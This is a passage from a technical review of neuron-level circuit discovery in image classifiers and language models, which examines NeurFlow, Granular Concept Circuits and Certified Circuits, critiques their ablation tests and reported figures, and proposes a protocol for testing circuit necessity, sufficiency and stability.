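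That weakening matters because NeurFlow selects 16 neurons together, and adding up their scores ignores redundancy and other interactions between sources. Lost overlap also has a maximum, so once most of the original patches have left the list, removing more neurons can have little further effect, however high their scores.

In the last ten layers of both networks, integrated gradients still correlated with the remaining overlap more strongly than every alternative tested except Gradient SHAP, a related method that did about as well but took longer. In FlyHack, by contrast, integrated gradients did worse than multiplying the activation by a single gradient. Cao and colleagues don't list that one-step estimate among their alternatives, but they did test layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a neuron's activation back through the layers in shares. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues,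 2024) describes the one-step estimate as a simple version of that method in ReLU networks. The two results may therefore conflict, or the best estimate may depend on the network and on what the researcher wants to predict.

Ranking sources by the size of the weights that connect them to the target, as earlier work on circuits did, takes less computation. Cao and colleagues compared the two rankings on 100 neurons in ten convolutional layers, with $\tau = 16$. Removing the core neurons left a smaller fraction of the original list than removing the sources with the largest weights, by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. At $k = 50$, that is about four more patches lost in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet. Ranking by weight size was therefore nearly as good in GoogLeNet, but it works only between layers separated by a single convolution.

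Other studies also favour gradients over weight size. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, removed the connections that seemed least important to a target neuron, then correlated its activations before and after the removal across 2,000 random ImageNet images. In all the networks tested, connections chosen by gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than those chosen by weight size. One AlexNet neuron's response stayed highly correlated with the original with only 13 of the 12,864 connections leading to it. Lost overlap ignores changes outside the top inputs, but this correlation would register them because it covers the neuron's whole range of activations.

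*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines individual weights rather than whole neurons. Among the largest tenth of weights, at most about 25 percent were also in the tenth that mattered most for accuracy, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

The choice of $k$ seems to have little effect on which neurons NeurFlow selects. Cao and colleagues varied it from 30 to 190 for 50 random neurons and compared the core neurons with those found at $k = 50$. On average, at least 14 of the 16 stayed the same, and the overlap was lowest in ResNet-50 at $k = 170$ and above. The semantic groups might be less stable, since a longer list can include patches with new content, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this here.

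### What grouping does for polysemantic neurons

Cao and colleagues hypothesize that networks identify features through groups of neurons because single neurons are ambiguous. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and violins, and another to dogs and oceans. Either neuron alone leaves two possibilities, but if both are active, the input probably shows a dog. NeurFlow would put both neurons in a dog group, because sharing one semantic group is enough. Such groups are useful, for example, for linking wrong "bee" predictions to flower petals. But the clustering algorithm forms the groups, so their existence is not evidence that the network uses them as units.

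Hamblin and colleagues provide better evidence for drawing separate edges to each meaning. They studied a neuron in AlexNet that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders, and extracted one circuit for each set of images. The two circuits used much the same connections in the first layer but different ones afterwards, and each preserved the response to its own images better than to the other set. When they split the images at random, so that both halves contained terriers and cylinders, the circuits were nearly the same. The same control would be useful in NeurFlow, because if random groups of patches produced edge weights as different as those of the semantic groups, the differences would be little evidence for separate edges.

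A neuron with more than one group is not necessarily polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from faceted ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is faceted, while one that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. The fur and eye groups in the dog-head example are also facets.

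NeurFlow's algorithm makes this harder to judge because it always splits a neuron's top images into at least two groups, even if the neuron has a single meaning. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) also clusters a neuron's top images, but its procedure can find just one cluster. For one neuron, it separated apples from sports after discarding a few net-like images because their cluster was too small. It found a single cluster for another neuron that has only one meaning.

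The groups also depend on NeurFlow's choice to cluster images by all the activations in the layer below, including those that have no effect on the target. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron in a ResNet that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images looked dissimilar when compared by activations, because some also contained aeroplanes or boats. Comparing them by how much each lower-level neuron contributed to the target largely avoids this problem. Across three ResNets, clustering the top images by contribution produced groups that were more visually distinct than those produced by clustering by activation.

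The advantage may be smaller in NeurFlow, because their activation-based clustering used the target's own layer rather than the one below, and because cropping removes some irrelevant content. Testing this would take little extra computation, since NeurFlow already computes each source's contribution to every top patch.

A larger limitation is that NeurFlow draws its patches from a single class. In the circuit for "dog", the neuron that responds to dogs and violins shows only its response to dogs, unless violins appear in the photographs. This keeps irrelevant meanings out of the edge weights, but the label describes only what the neuron does for that class. Restricting the analysis to top patches hides further meanings. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cites earlier work that found 31 percent of neurons polysemantic at their highest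 activations, and estimates that about 85 percent are when weaker activations are included.

Cao and colleagues focused on convolutional networks and left other architectures to future work. They expect the method to transfer once a researcher decides what counts as a neuron, such as a hidden unit or an attention head. Grouping top inputs already works for individual neurons in language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates the text segments that activate a neuron in a Llama model into three clusters, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) clusters highly activating texts by meaning and describes each cluster. Neither paper tests the connections between neurons. In a transformer, attention can carry a source neuron's effect to other patches or words, so the importance score would have to include effects across positions as well as within them.

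## Testing whether a circuit matters to the model's output

Granular Concept Circuits and NeurFlow both score connections one step at a time, so a circuit can pass every threshold and still have little effect on the network's final output. To measure that effect, researchers ablate a whole set of neurons at once and record the output. They ablate the circuit to test whether it is necessary, and ablate everything else to test whether it is sufficient.

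Arora and colleagues put both results on a common scale. Let $m$ be a measure of the output, such as a logit. They compute it for the intact network ($M$), for the circuit alone ($C$), for the network without the circuit ($M \setminus C$), and with every neuron ablated ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{share left} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

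Ideally, the circuit alone keeps all of the output, a score of 1, and the rest of the network keeps none of it, a score of 0. Suppose the "dog" logit is 10 in the intact network and 2 with every neuron ablated, a difference of 8. If the logit is 9 with only the circuit, the circuit keeps 7/8 of that difference, or 0.875. If it is 4 without the circuit, the rest of the network keeps 2/8, or 0.25. The two scores add up to more than 1 because the circuit and the rest of the network can each produce some of the same output.

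Neuron-level circuits can come close to the ideal on both scores. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuits and 40 other pairs to test them.

### When the two tests disagree

A circuit can be sufficient but not necessary if other parts of the network can replace it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. The circuit it found consists of attention heads, the parts of an attention step that copy information between words. Removing all the main heads that copy the correct name to the output reduced the model's preference for that name by only 5 percent, because other heads copied it instead.

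The paper illustrates the problem with two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which can produce the output. Each is sufficient and neither is necessary, but a full explanation should include both. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, which removes the same parts $K$ from the circuit and from the whole model. If $F$ is the average output, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

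should be small for every $K$ within the circuit. If $C$ contains only one of the parallel circuits, removing it leaves $C$ with nothing, while the model still works. The gap is then large.

A large circuit has too many subsets $K$ to test them all. The GPT-2 circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance on its own, and randomly chosen subsets gave small gaps. But a search for the worst cases found gaps as large as 87 percent of the model's original output.

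*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for neurons. It tested 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, each of which predicts the next word in a simple story. On their own, 14 scored at least 0.95, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Removing the circuit cut the predicted word's probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some words, much of the probability remained, which indicates redundant pathways.

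A circuit is necessary but not sufficient when it has to work together with other parts of the model. For example, if the "dog" logit rises only when fur and eye neurons are both active, the fur neurons alone can't raise it.

Researchers often call circuits "faithful" or "complete" without meaning the same tests:

| Work | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | The circuit alone performs like the model | Circuit and model still perform alike after losing the same parts |
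| Arora and colleagues | The circuit alone preserves the output | Removing the circuit destroys the output |
| Kwon and colleagues | Removing the circuit lowers the output | Removing equally many other neurons barely lowers it |
| Cao and colleagues | Keeping the circuit preserves accuracy and removing it lowers accuracy (they say "fidelity") | Adding more neurons barely improves accuracy |

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) measures completeness the same way as Arora and colleagues, while *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the first definition in the table. The entry for Kwon and colleagues describes their experiments, which differ from their stated definitions. They define a faithful circuit as one that can perform the task on its own, which requires testing sufficiency, but they test necessity.

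### Removing Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet images and ablated the neurons in each image's circuits. For comparison, they ablated the same number of neurons chosen at random, and the same number from outside the circuits. The table gives the average logit in each condition. The last row is recomputed from the four networks.

| Network | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
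|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |
| Average fall | – | 8.61 | 2.35 | 1.60 |

The published averages are 8.60, 2.35 and 1.74, so the last one doesn't match the average of its rows. The paper's text also gives 8.67 as the fall "in ResNets", but the average for the two ResNets is 11.02. These errors don't affect the conclusion, and the corrected figure for outside neurons is slightly more favourable to the method.

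In every network, removing the circuit lowered the logit more than removing random neurons or neurons outside the circuit, but the margin varied. In ResNet-50 the logit fell by 10.76, seven times as much as when random neurons were removed. In MobileNetV3 it fell by 4.39, less than twice as much as with random neurons. Removing random neurons lowered the logit more than removing neurons outside the circuit in all four networks, probably because some of the random neurons belonged to the circuits.

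A lower logit does not necessarily change the network's answer. If the "dog" logit falls from 17 to 6 and the "cat" logit from 12 to 1, the network still prefers "dog" by the same margin. For transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead, because these networks rescale their activations in a way that can hide changes in the logits. The results, in percent, were:

| Network | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
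|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61 | 58.47 | 77.19 |
| Swin-T | 81.92 | 36.92 | 81.34 |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19 | 23.78 | 59.75 |
| Average | 73.57 | 39.72 | 72.76 |

This is stronger evidence that the circuits matter, since the networks' answers changed. ViT lost only 18 points, compared with 45 for Swin-T. The transformer experiment had no separate control with neurons from outside the circuits.

Kwon and colleagues don't report how many neurons they removed or how much the results varied between images. They also don't make clear whether they removed an image's circuits one at a time or all together. If they removed the circuits together, the results show that the merged set matters, but one or two circuits could be responsible for most of the effect.

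The control removes only as many neurons from outside the circuit as the circuit contains. Most of the network may remain intact, so the control doesn't test whether the circuit is sufficient either.

### The effect of the threshold

Kwon and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with the initial threshold for the Neuron Sensitivity Score at the 95th, 90th, 80th, 70th and 60th percentiles, where lower percentiles admit more neurons. They concluded that the damage from ablation stayed largely the same, and suggest that only a small part of the network is actively engaged with any one image. They base their recommended range of thresholds on this finding and on the drawbacks of looser thresholds, which require more computation and may produce redundant circuits.

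The published figures support the finding only loosely. The row for circuit removal gives four logits for five thresholds: 6.41, 6.60, 10.42 and 6.92. The first matches the main experiment, which indicates that the main experiment used the 95th percentile, but it is unclear which threshold has no logit. The row also gives an average fall of 5.66, although all four logits imply a fall of more than 6. That average would require a missing logit of about 25.8, far above the intact network's.

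The intact network's logit also varies between thresholds, from 16.52 to 17.28. The threshold can't affect a network with nothing removed, so the researchers presumably used different images each time. Some of the variation in the circuit results may therefore come from the images. Repeating the experiment with the same images at every threshold, and reporting the circuit sizes, would show how much the additional neurons contribute.

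### Choosing a fair control

The random and outside neurons are weak controls because the rules for choosing roots and connections select only neurons active on the query. Many other neurons have activations at or near zero on any given image, so setting them to zero changes little or nothing.

Suppose two neurons each add 0.5 to the "dog" logit per unit of activation. One is in the circuit and has an activation of 8, and the other is outside it and has an activation of 0.2. Removing the first lowers the logit by 4, while removing the second lowers it by 0.1. This difference comes entirely from how active the neurons are.

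A fairer control would pair each circuit neuron with a neuron outside the circuit, in the same layer and equally active on the query. If removing the circuit still did more damage than removing the matched neurons, the tracing would have found something that ranking neurons by activation does not.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use statistical tests to check whether a circuit outperforms a chosen percentage of random circuits. How hard the test is to pass depends on how the researcher chooses to draw the random circuits.

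Researchers also devised three strict tests. The circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as the full model is to outperform it, the model's performance without the circuit should be statistically independent of its normal performance, and every connection in the circuit should be necessary. Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained language models, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none, though all four differed greatly from randomly chosen parts of the network.

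### Testing the concept

Even with a matched control, removing a circuit would test only whether it affects the class logit, not whether it represents the concept it is labeled with. The sky circuit in the scoreboard photograph could represent sky perfectly and have no effect on the "scoreboard" logit. Removing the clock circuit could lower that logit a great deal even if its neurons responded to any round object.

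To test the label, a researcher could compare the effect of removing the neurons on images with and without the concept. Cao and colleagues did something similar with three groups of neurons in the NeurFlow circuit for "bee", which they describe as pink petals, green background and bee. When they removed each group, the images whose "bee" logit fell most contained the corresponding feature.

This check is partly circular, however, because removing a group tends to have the largest effect on images that activate it strongly, and the group's description comes from the patches that activate it most. An independent test would use pairs of photographs that differ only in whether petals are present. Removing the petal neurons should then have a large effect on the photograph with petals and little effect on the other.

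### Keeping and removing NeurFlow's core neurons

Cao and colleagues tested whether NeurFlow's core neurons were necessary and sufficient for classification, using 50 random classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. For each class, they either removed the core neurons or kept only those, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after doing the same to an equal number of random neurons. They did this in single layers and in all layers from the classifier down to a chosen layer.

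Removing the core neurons always hurt accuracy more than removing random neurons. The largest difference was in GoogLeNet's layer 5a, where accuracy dropped to nearly zero without the core neurons and barely changed without the random ones. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random neurons.

The sufficiency results depended on how many core neurons NeurFlow selected for each target. With 4 or 8, accuracy was unstable and sometimes fell considerably. In another experiment, on ten classes, accuracy losses became negligible with 20 or 24, and results were almost the same for both.

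A circuit can score well on a class without being able to recognise it. A network that keeps only the neurons that support "dog" might answer "dog" for every photograph, and would then score perfectly on dogs. Cao and colleagues don't report how the reduced networks performed on images of other classes, so their results don't rule this out. Their random controls have the same weakness as those of Kwon and colleagues, because they match the number of neurons but not their activations.

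To test completeness, Cao and colleagues started with 16 core neurons per target and added 50 percent more neurons in each layer, chosen for their estimated influence on the output. The added neurons barely improved accuracy in ResNet-50, but improved it by 25 percent in GoogLeNet in the most demanding case, at layer 5b. They conclude that NeurFlow ensures completeness when the number of core neurons is large enough.

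The experiment can't support that conclusion if the network has redundant pathways. In the example with two parallel circuits, adding the second to the first would not improve the output, because the first already produces it. The researcher would conclude that nothing was missing, although the network uses both. Removing the first circuit from the intact network would reveal the second.

### A necessary circuit that fails on its own

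In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. Like Chen and colleagues, they replaced the feed-forward layers with learned features, 49,152 per layer. They then traced a circuit back from the logit for each icon.

The circuits were necessary. The researchers disrupted features with random noise, starting with the paths that contributed most to the logit. At the highest noise level, the typical probability of the correct label fell by a factor of about 4 when they disrupted the smallest portion of the circuit and about 30 when they disrupted the largest. Applying the same noise to equally many features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1 percent.

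The sufficiency test kept the circuit and ablated all other features with noise. The logit was then close to its value with everything ablated, no better than with a random set of features of the same size. The other features were then restored gradually, starting with the most active. The logit reached 50 percent of its original value with 3 percent of them restored, and 98 percent with 4 percent restored. In control runs with a random circuit, a random order of restoration, or both, restoring 4 percent brought the logit to only 22 to 24 percent.

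When Ding and colleagues kept a random circuit instead of the real one, the logit stayed near the baseline even after they restored all the outside features. This rules out the possibility that any sufficiently active set of features would work. They call the circuit a necessary backbone that needs a small set of other features.

The complement may be larger than it seems. Four percent of 49,152 is nearly 2,000 features per layer, while at most 1,024 are active at any one patch. If the percentages refer to all features outside the circuit, the restored set could include many that were active on the icon. The noise may also have disrupted the output directly, as well as removing information, so the circuit alone might do better with a less disruptive replacement.

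These results come from learned features rather than neurons, so they may not apply to Granular Concept Circuits. But they show that a circuit can pass a necessity test by a wide margin and still fail to produce the output on its own. The ablations by Kwon and colleagues therefore don't establish that their circuits are sufficient.

### Testing the connections

Ablating a neuron removes all its connections, including those the circuit leaves out. Most of the experiments above therefore test which neurons belong in the circuit but not whether the edges between them are right.

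Makou and colleagues tested circuits made of larger components in language models in two ways, keeping either all outgoing connections of each selected component or only the connections in the circuit. Keeping all outgoing connections raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can thus seem sufficient because the test lets information pass through connections outside the circuit.

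Kwon and colleagues tested edges only in the last block of ResNet-50. They removed edges one at a time in descending order of Neuron Sensitivity Score, and in a second experiment added them in the same order. Performance fell as they removed the top edges and rose as they added them. The curves were slightly less steep than those for Rajaram and colleagues' gradient-based method. The result supports the ranking of edges within one block, but doesn't show that a whole circuit works with only its own connections.

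Two tests of the same connections can give different results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the size of the units, the replacement value and whether to ablate neurons or edges. The seven earlier studies it compares each used a different combination.

A researcher can test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it, or by running the network on a photograph of a cat and copying in the circuit's activations from a photograph of a dog. In the second test, the answer should change to "dog" if the circuit is sufficient. However, copying activations lets information about the dog leave the circuit through other connections, while ablating those connections keeps the information inside the circuit. The same circuit could therefore pass one test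 and fail the other.

### Ratings by people

Kwon and colleagues also asked 33 people to judge pictures of their circuits. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the circuits 3.65 on average for relevance to the query, 4.0 for diversity of concepts and 4.45 for how well circuits found from several images represented those images. More than 90 percent found the connections appropriate, and 70 percent preferred the circuits to those of another visual method. Kwon and colleagues suggest that relevance scored lowest because the circuits also include background elements.

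Such ratings can show that the images in a circuit look alike, that people recognise something the images share, and that this shared feature seems related to the query. This is useful because a circuit that nobody can interpret explains little. But the participants saw cropped images chosen from each neuron's top inputs, so their ratings cannot show whether the network uses the circuit or how the neurons respond to other images.

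A score of 3.65 out of 5 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In a study by Ding and colleagues, people rated how well icons matched their labels, giving real labels an average of 3.86 and random ones 1.85, so they were not simply agreeing with every label. In a second study, three people judged links between a concept in the circuit and the abstract idea it was meant to support. They found a specific relation in 74.6 percent of the real links and 22.9 percent of mismatched ones.

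*Sparse Feature Circuits* had people rate random neurons as well as neurons from its circuits. A similar study of Granular Concept Circuits would show participants some queries with their own circuits and others with circuits from different images, without telling them which are which. In a harder task, participants would predict from the pictures which of two new images will activate the circuit more. Success would show that the pictures convey something about the neurons' behaviour beyond their top inputs.

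### A short test protocol

1. Before testing, choose the output measure, the replacement value and the units to ablate. Use the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up as well as accuracy. For a class circuit, set aside images that played no part in finding it.

2. Remove each circuit separately, then all of them together. Report the number of neurons and the spread of results across images.

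3. Keep only the circuit and ablate everything else, first with all connections between the remaining neurons and then with only the circuit's own edges. For a class circuit, include images of other classes.

4. Repeat both tests on random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer and similar activations. If the circuit beats all of 59 such sets, a researcher can conclude at the 5 percent significance level that it would beat more than 95 percent of them.

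5. If the circuit is sufficient but not necessary, look for backups by searching the network that remains after its removal. If it is necessary but not sufficient, restore outside neurons in order of activation and record how many the output needs.

6. Test each concept label on new images that differ only in whether the concept is present.

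## Checking whether the same circuit is found again

A circuit can pass all these tests and still depend on which images the researcher chose. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for "dog" from 50 photographs, swaps five of them for other dog photographs and runs the same method again. If the two circuits share only half their neurons, it is unclear whether either one describes how the network recognises dogs.

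Sampling noise may cause the method to find different circuits on different samples. A neuron's average score over 50 photographs differs from its average over all dog photographs, and the size of the error changes with the sample. Thresholds can magnify small errors. With a cut-off of 0.20, a neuron that scores 0.201 on one sample and 0.199 on the next is included in the first circuit but not the second. A sample may also contain a spurious cue, such as leashes in most of the dog photographs. Finally, the network may have two groups of neurons that perform the same function, and the method may pick whichever scores slightly higher on the sample.

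These causes can combine. If two redundant routes have nearly equal scores, for example, sampling noise decides which one the method selects. Different tests help to separate them:

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat the search with larger samples | The circuits become more alike |
| Borderline threshold | Look up the scores of the neurons that come and go | The scores lie close to the cut-off |
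| Spurious cue | Remove the images that contain the cue | The neurons that respond to it leave the circuit |
| Redundant routes | Ablate the two circuits separately, then together | Ablating both does far more damage than ablating either |

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample and measures its stability by the Jaccard index between circuits from different samples. The index has to be compared with the value expected by chance, which depends on circuit size. Two random circuits have an index of about 0.05 if each contains 10 percent of a network's neurons, and about 0.54 if each contains 70 percent.

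*CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many configurations of thresholds and other settings, and counts how often each connection appears. It then sorts connections into a stable core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. The experiments used only short factual prompts on language models with one to two billion parameters.

Better scoring can reduce sampling noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four sets of 1,000 sentences from a pool of about 10,000 and used each set to search for a circuit. They compared two ways of scoring a connection as the input changes gradually from one sentence to a contrasting one. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in activation by the average gradient, while conductance multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step. Suppose an activation rises by 2 in the first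 half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 3. Conductance gives the true contribution, 2, but integrated gradients give 4, because they multiply the change of 2 by the average gradient of 2. Circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much with conductance as with integrated gradients. NeurFlow avoids this error because it scales the source neurons' activations directly, in equal steps, which makes the two scores the same.

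### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search on many random subsets of the images and let the results vote on each neuron. The procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as 50 photographs of one class.

2. Delete each image with probability $p$, independently of the others. With $p = 0.6$, about 20 of the 50 remain.

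3. Run the discovery method on the remaining images and record which neurons it selects.

4. Repeat the deletion and the search 1,000 times. A neuron's vote share is the fraction of runs that select it.

5. Include the neuron if its vote share is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its vote share is below $1 - \tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the neuron out of the circuit.

With $\tau = 0.95$, the "dog" circuit would include a dog-head neuron that 990 of the 1,000 runs select. The procedure would exclude a wheel neuron that 3 runs select and abstain on a grass neuron that 620 select.

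Because 1,000 runs only estimate a neuron's true vote share, 951 votes are not enough. Anani and colleagues require strong statistical evidence that the true share exceeds $\tau$, and they correct for testing 3,840 neurons at once. At their overall error rate of 0.1 percent, a neuron needs about 982 votes.

The procedure comes with a guarantee against small changes to the images. Adding, deleting or replacing one image counts as one edit, and the guarantee holds for up to $r$ edits, where

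$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the settings for image classifiers, the fraction is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 = 1.17$, so $r = 1$.

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose the researcher replaces one photograph. In 60 percent of runs, the random deletion removes that photograph anyway, so the discovery method sees exactly the same images as before. Only the other 40 percent of runs can give a different result. A neuron with a vote share above 0.95 therefore keeps more than 0.55, which is still a majority. With $r$ edits, a fraction $p^r$ of the runs stay the same, and the majority is safe as long as

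$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$$

Solving for $r$ gives the formula. With two edits, only 36 percent of runs are sure to stay the same, so the vote share could fall to 0.31.

Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that a certified neuron stays certified after up to $r$ edits, but their proof shows only that the majority vote can't flip, not that the vote share still meets the 0.95 threshold. After one swap, a neuron's vote share could fall from 0.96 to 0.90, and the procedure would then abstain on it. Another neuron's share could rise from 0.94 to 0.96, and that neuron would enter the circuit. The circuit can therefore change after a single edit, although an included neuron can't become an excluded one.

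Stronger guarantees require deleting more photographs. To certify a circuit for $r = 11$ edits, the deletion probability $p$ must be about 0.95, which leaves fewer than three of 50 photographs on average. For $r = 59$, $p$ must be about 0.99, which leaves less than one on average. With 50 photographs per class, accuracy dropped noticeably at these settings. With 1,000 per class, circuits certified for 59 edits were more accurate than ordinary circuits on every dataset.

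Repeated runs add little computation when the discovery method averages separate scores for each image. The researchers compute those scores once, store them and average a different subset in each run. For one class in the image classifier ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, while a single ordinary search took 1.0 second.

### The accuracy of certified circuits

In their main experiment, Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101. Their discovery method ranks the output channels of each of the network's four stages by a gradient-based relevance score and keeps the same top fraction in each stage. It doesn't trace connections. To test a circuit, they set all other channels to zero and measured how often the network still gave the right class. They tried a range of circuit sizes and reported the best accuracy, with the following results:

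| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Ordinary size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| OOD-CV: unusual poses, settings and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
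| ImageNet-O: objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Size is the fraction of channels in the circuit. The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than the ordinary ones on all five datasets. Circuits chosen by a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs also beat the ordinary ones but did much worse than the certified ones, so the strict threshold improves the circuits beyond what averaging achieves.

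But as with NeurFlow's core neurons, the reported accuracy covers only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always outputs that class would score perfectly. A crocodile circuit that outputs "crocodile" for 94 percent of crocodile images and 90 percent of other images would score 0.94, although it barely distinguishes crocodiles from other classes.

This may help explain why the circuits outperform the network they come from. The full network chooses among 1,000 classes. Removing channels that support the other classes makes the circuit's own class more likely to be predicted, whatever the image shows. On ImageNet-A, that could turn many of the network's errors into correct answers and raise accuracy from 0.07 to 0.94, even if the circuits recognize the object no better than the network does.

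The ImageNet-O result also suggests that the circuits are biased towards their own class. The images show objects outside the 1,000 classes, so no class is correct, and a score of 0.98 can only show how readily the circuits give their own class as the answer. Anani and colleagues also found that accuracy falls when a circuit grows beyond a certain size. They attribute this to competing or spurious features, which is compatible with such a bias. Running every circuit on images of other classes and counting how often it gives its own class would measure the bias directly.

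Another problem with the ImageNet result is that the researchers tested the circuits on the same 50 photographs per class that they used to find them.

Their experiments on the language model GPT-2 small give more convincing evidence about circuit size. The correct answer varies from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can't succeed by always giving the same one, and the researchers tested circuits on new prompts. On three tasks, certified circuits had 58, 38 and 75 percent fewer connections than ordinary circuits and matched their perfect accuracy. These figures are somewhat biased in the method's favour because the researchers chose the settings for each task by test performance.

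The gains for image classifiers also depend on the discovery method and the network. When Anani and colleagues ranked ResNet-101's channels by activation instead of relevance, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.82. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points on any dataset.

For "digital watch", many of the neurons the procedure abstained on responded to hands and wrists, while the certified neurons responded to watch faces. This suggests that voting can remove some spurious cues. However, it can't remove a cue that appears in nearly every image. If 48 of 50 dog photographs contain a leash, almost every random subset will contain leashes, and a leash neuron could win nearly all the votes.

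Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times with different random deletions, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.97. Because every repeat used the same 50 photographs, this shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the vote stable, but it doesn't show that other photographs would give the same circuit. In a harder test, the researchers searched again on each of the shifted datasets and compared the circuits with those from ImageNet. Certified circuits generally matched their ImageNet counterparts more closely than ordinary ones did, except on ImageNet-O, where the similarity varied widely from class to class for both kinds.

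### Different circuits that work alike

Voting treats disagreement between runs as a reason to leave a neuron out. But if the network has redundant routes, two runs can find different, equally valid circuits.

Makou and colleagues tested this in five language models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition with words from all four. They drew three samples for each condition, which gave 75 circuits across the five models, each made up of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

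The circuits varied greatly even within a band. The average Jaccard index between circuits from two samples of the same band was 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, the average was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. In the largest model, 21 to 27 percent of a band's connections appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet a circuit from one sample performed almost exactly as well on another sample from the same band, with average accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

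If the model processed rare and common words differently, connections that appeared in only one band's circuits should have helped mainly with that band. Makou and colleagues added these connections to the ones that all conditions shared and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the connections' own band. Many of these connections were also borderline, since 59 to 84 percent ranked too low on an independent measure of importance to be included in a circuit of the same size.

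To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. Ablation confirmed that these two rules relied on different components in six models. In those models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

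These results are strong evidence that differences in structure alone don't imply different computations. But they concern large components, so the same circuit could still contain neurons that specialise in rare or common words.

They also show that strict voting can discard connections the circuit needs. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. Those found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99 percent in every model except the smallest. If half the runs find one route and half find another, each route gets about 50 percent of the votes, and a threshold of 0.95 removes both. This is most likely with methods that prune connections one at a time, as Makou and colleagues' did, because removing one route makes the other indispensable. Anani and colleagues' ranking scores each channel separately,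 so two redundant channels can both pass.

Vision transformers show similar variation. *Seeing Through Circuits* searched for 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 images, and reports Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. At those values, two circuits of equal size share 75 to 89 percent of their connections. A stable core of 34.5 percent of connections appeared in at least nine-tenths of the runs for a class. Connections from attention heads were the least stable.

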